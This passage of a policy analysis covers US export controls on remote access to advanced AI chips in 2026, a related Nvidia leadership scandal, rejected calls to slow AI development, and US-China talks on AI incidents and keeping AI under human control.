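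The administration tightened another part of the policy in mid-November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China, or in several other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, equal to about 2,400 A100 chips, which each scored 4,992 under the 2022 rule. Linked data centres are counted together, and the limit can apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer.

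Exporters now also need licences to send certain advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. The same rule formally cancelled Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader system of chip controls that the administration had already said it would not enforce.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, issued the rule but was unusually keen to say who was behind it. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this as a sign of a split inside the government. It also noted that the bureau had previously told cloud companies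 that providing computing power was not an export, and had supported a new law, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control that service. The courts may therefore have to decide whether the rule is valid.

A scandal partly explains the new rule's timing. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who once led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Before he resigned, Nvidia had said its board had no reason to believe that national security or company secrets were compromised, and China called the spying allegations groundless. Megaspeed rents computing power in south-east Asia to Chinese companies, the practice the rule restricts. The race framing had been just as popular a year earlier, when the administration was preparing to sell H200s.

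### Calls for a slowdown and talks with China

In July 2026, AI company employees wrote to the government about the pace of AI development in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Bessent answered that China would not pause, which is both a prediction of how Beijing would respond to an American offer and a reason never to make that offer.

Trump was blunter in September, two days after Amodei published a call to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Amodei had accepted the race framing by limiting his proposal to what the American lead would allow, and Sam Altman and Musk had also supported a slower pace, but Trump still rejected a slowdown.

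Yet the two governments were already talking about AI. On 21 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported candid and constructive exchanges during trade consultations. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week, they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

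In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected it to help prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the countries' interests would not always coincide. He did not list a pause or any other limit on the speed of development among the aims, so the dialogue will not test his forecast about China unless someone adds one.

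Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a meeting Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. If a discussion between the two leaders counts as the promised exchange, it took place on time. It is less clear whether the specialists have started work. Neither Bessent's account the next day nor the Chinese account summarised in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) mentions a separate session on testing or incidents.

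The leaders did agree, according to Bessent, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen conversation came closer to the older safety concern, reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

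These talks are some evidence against Jeffrey Ding's fear that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, since Washington issued the remote-access rule only days before the Shenzhen meeting. But keeping a human involved in major operations is a small concession for either army, and each has its own reasons to want commanders in charge. A limit on training powerful models would be a much harder test of cooperation. Bessent insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and said American labs must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.
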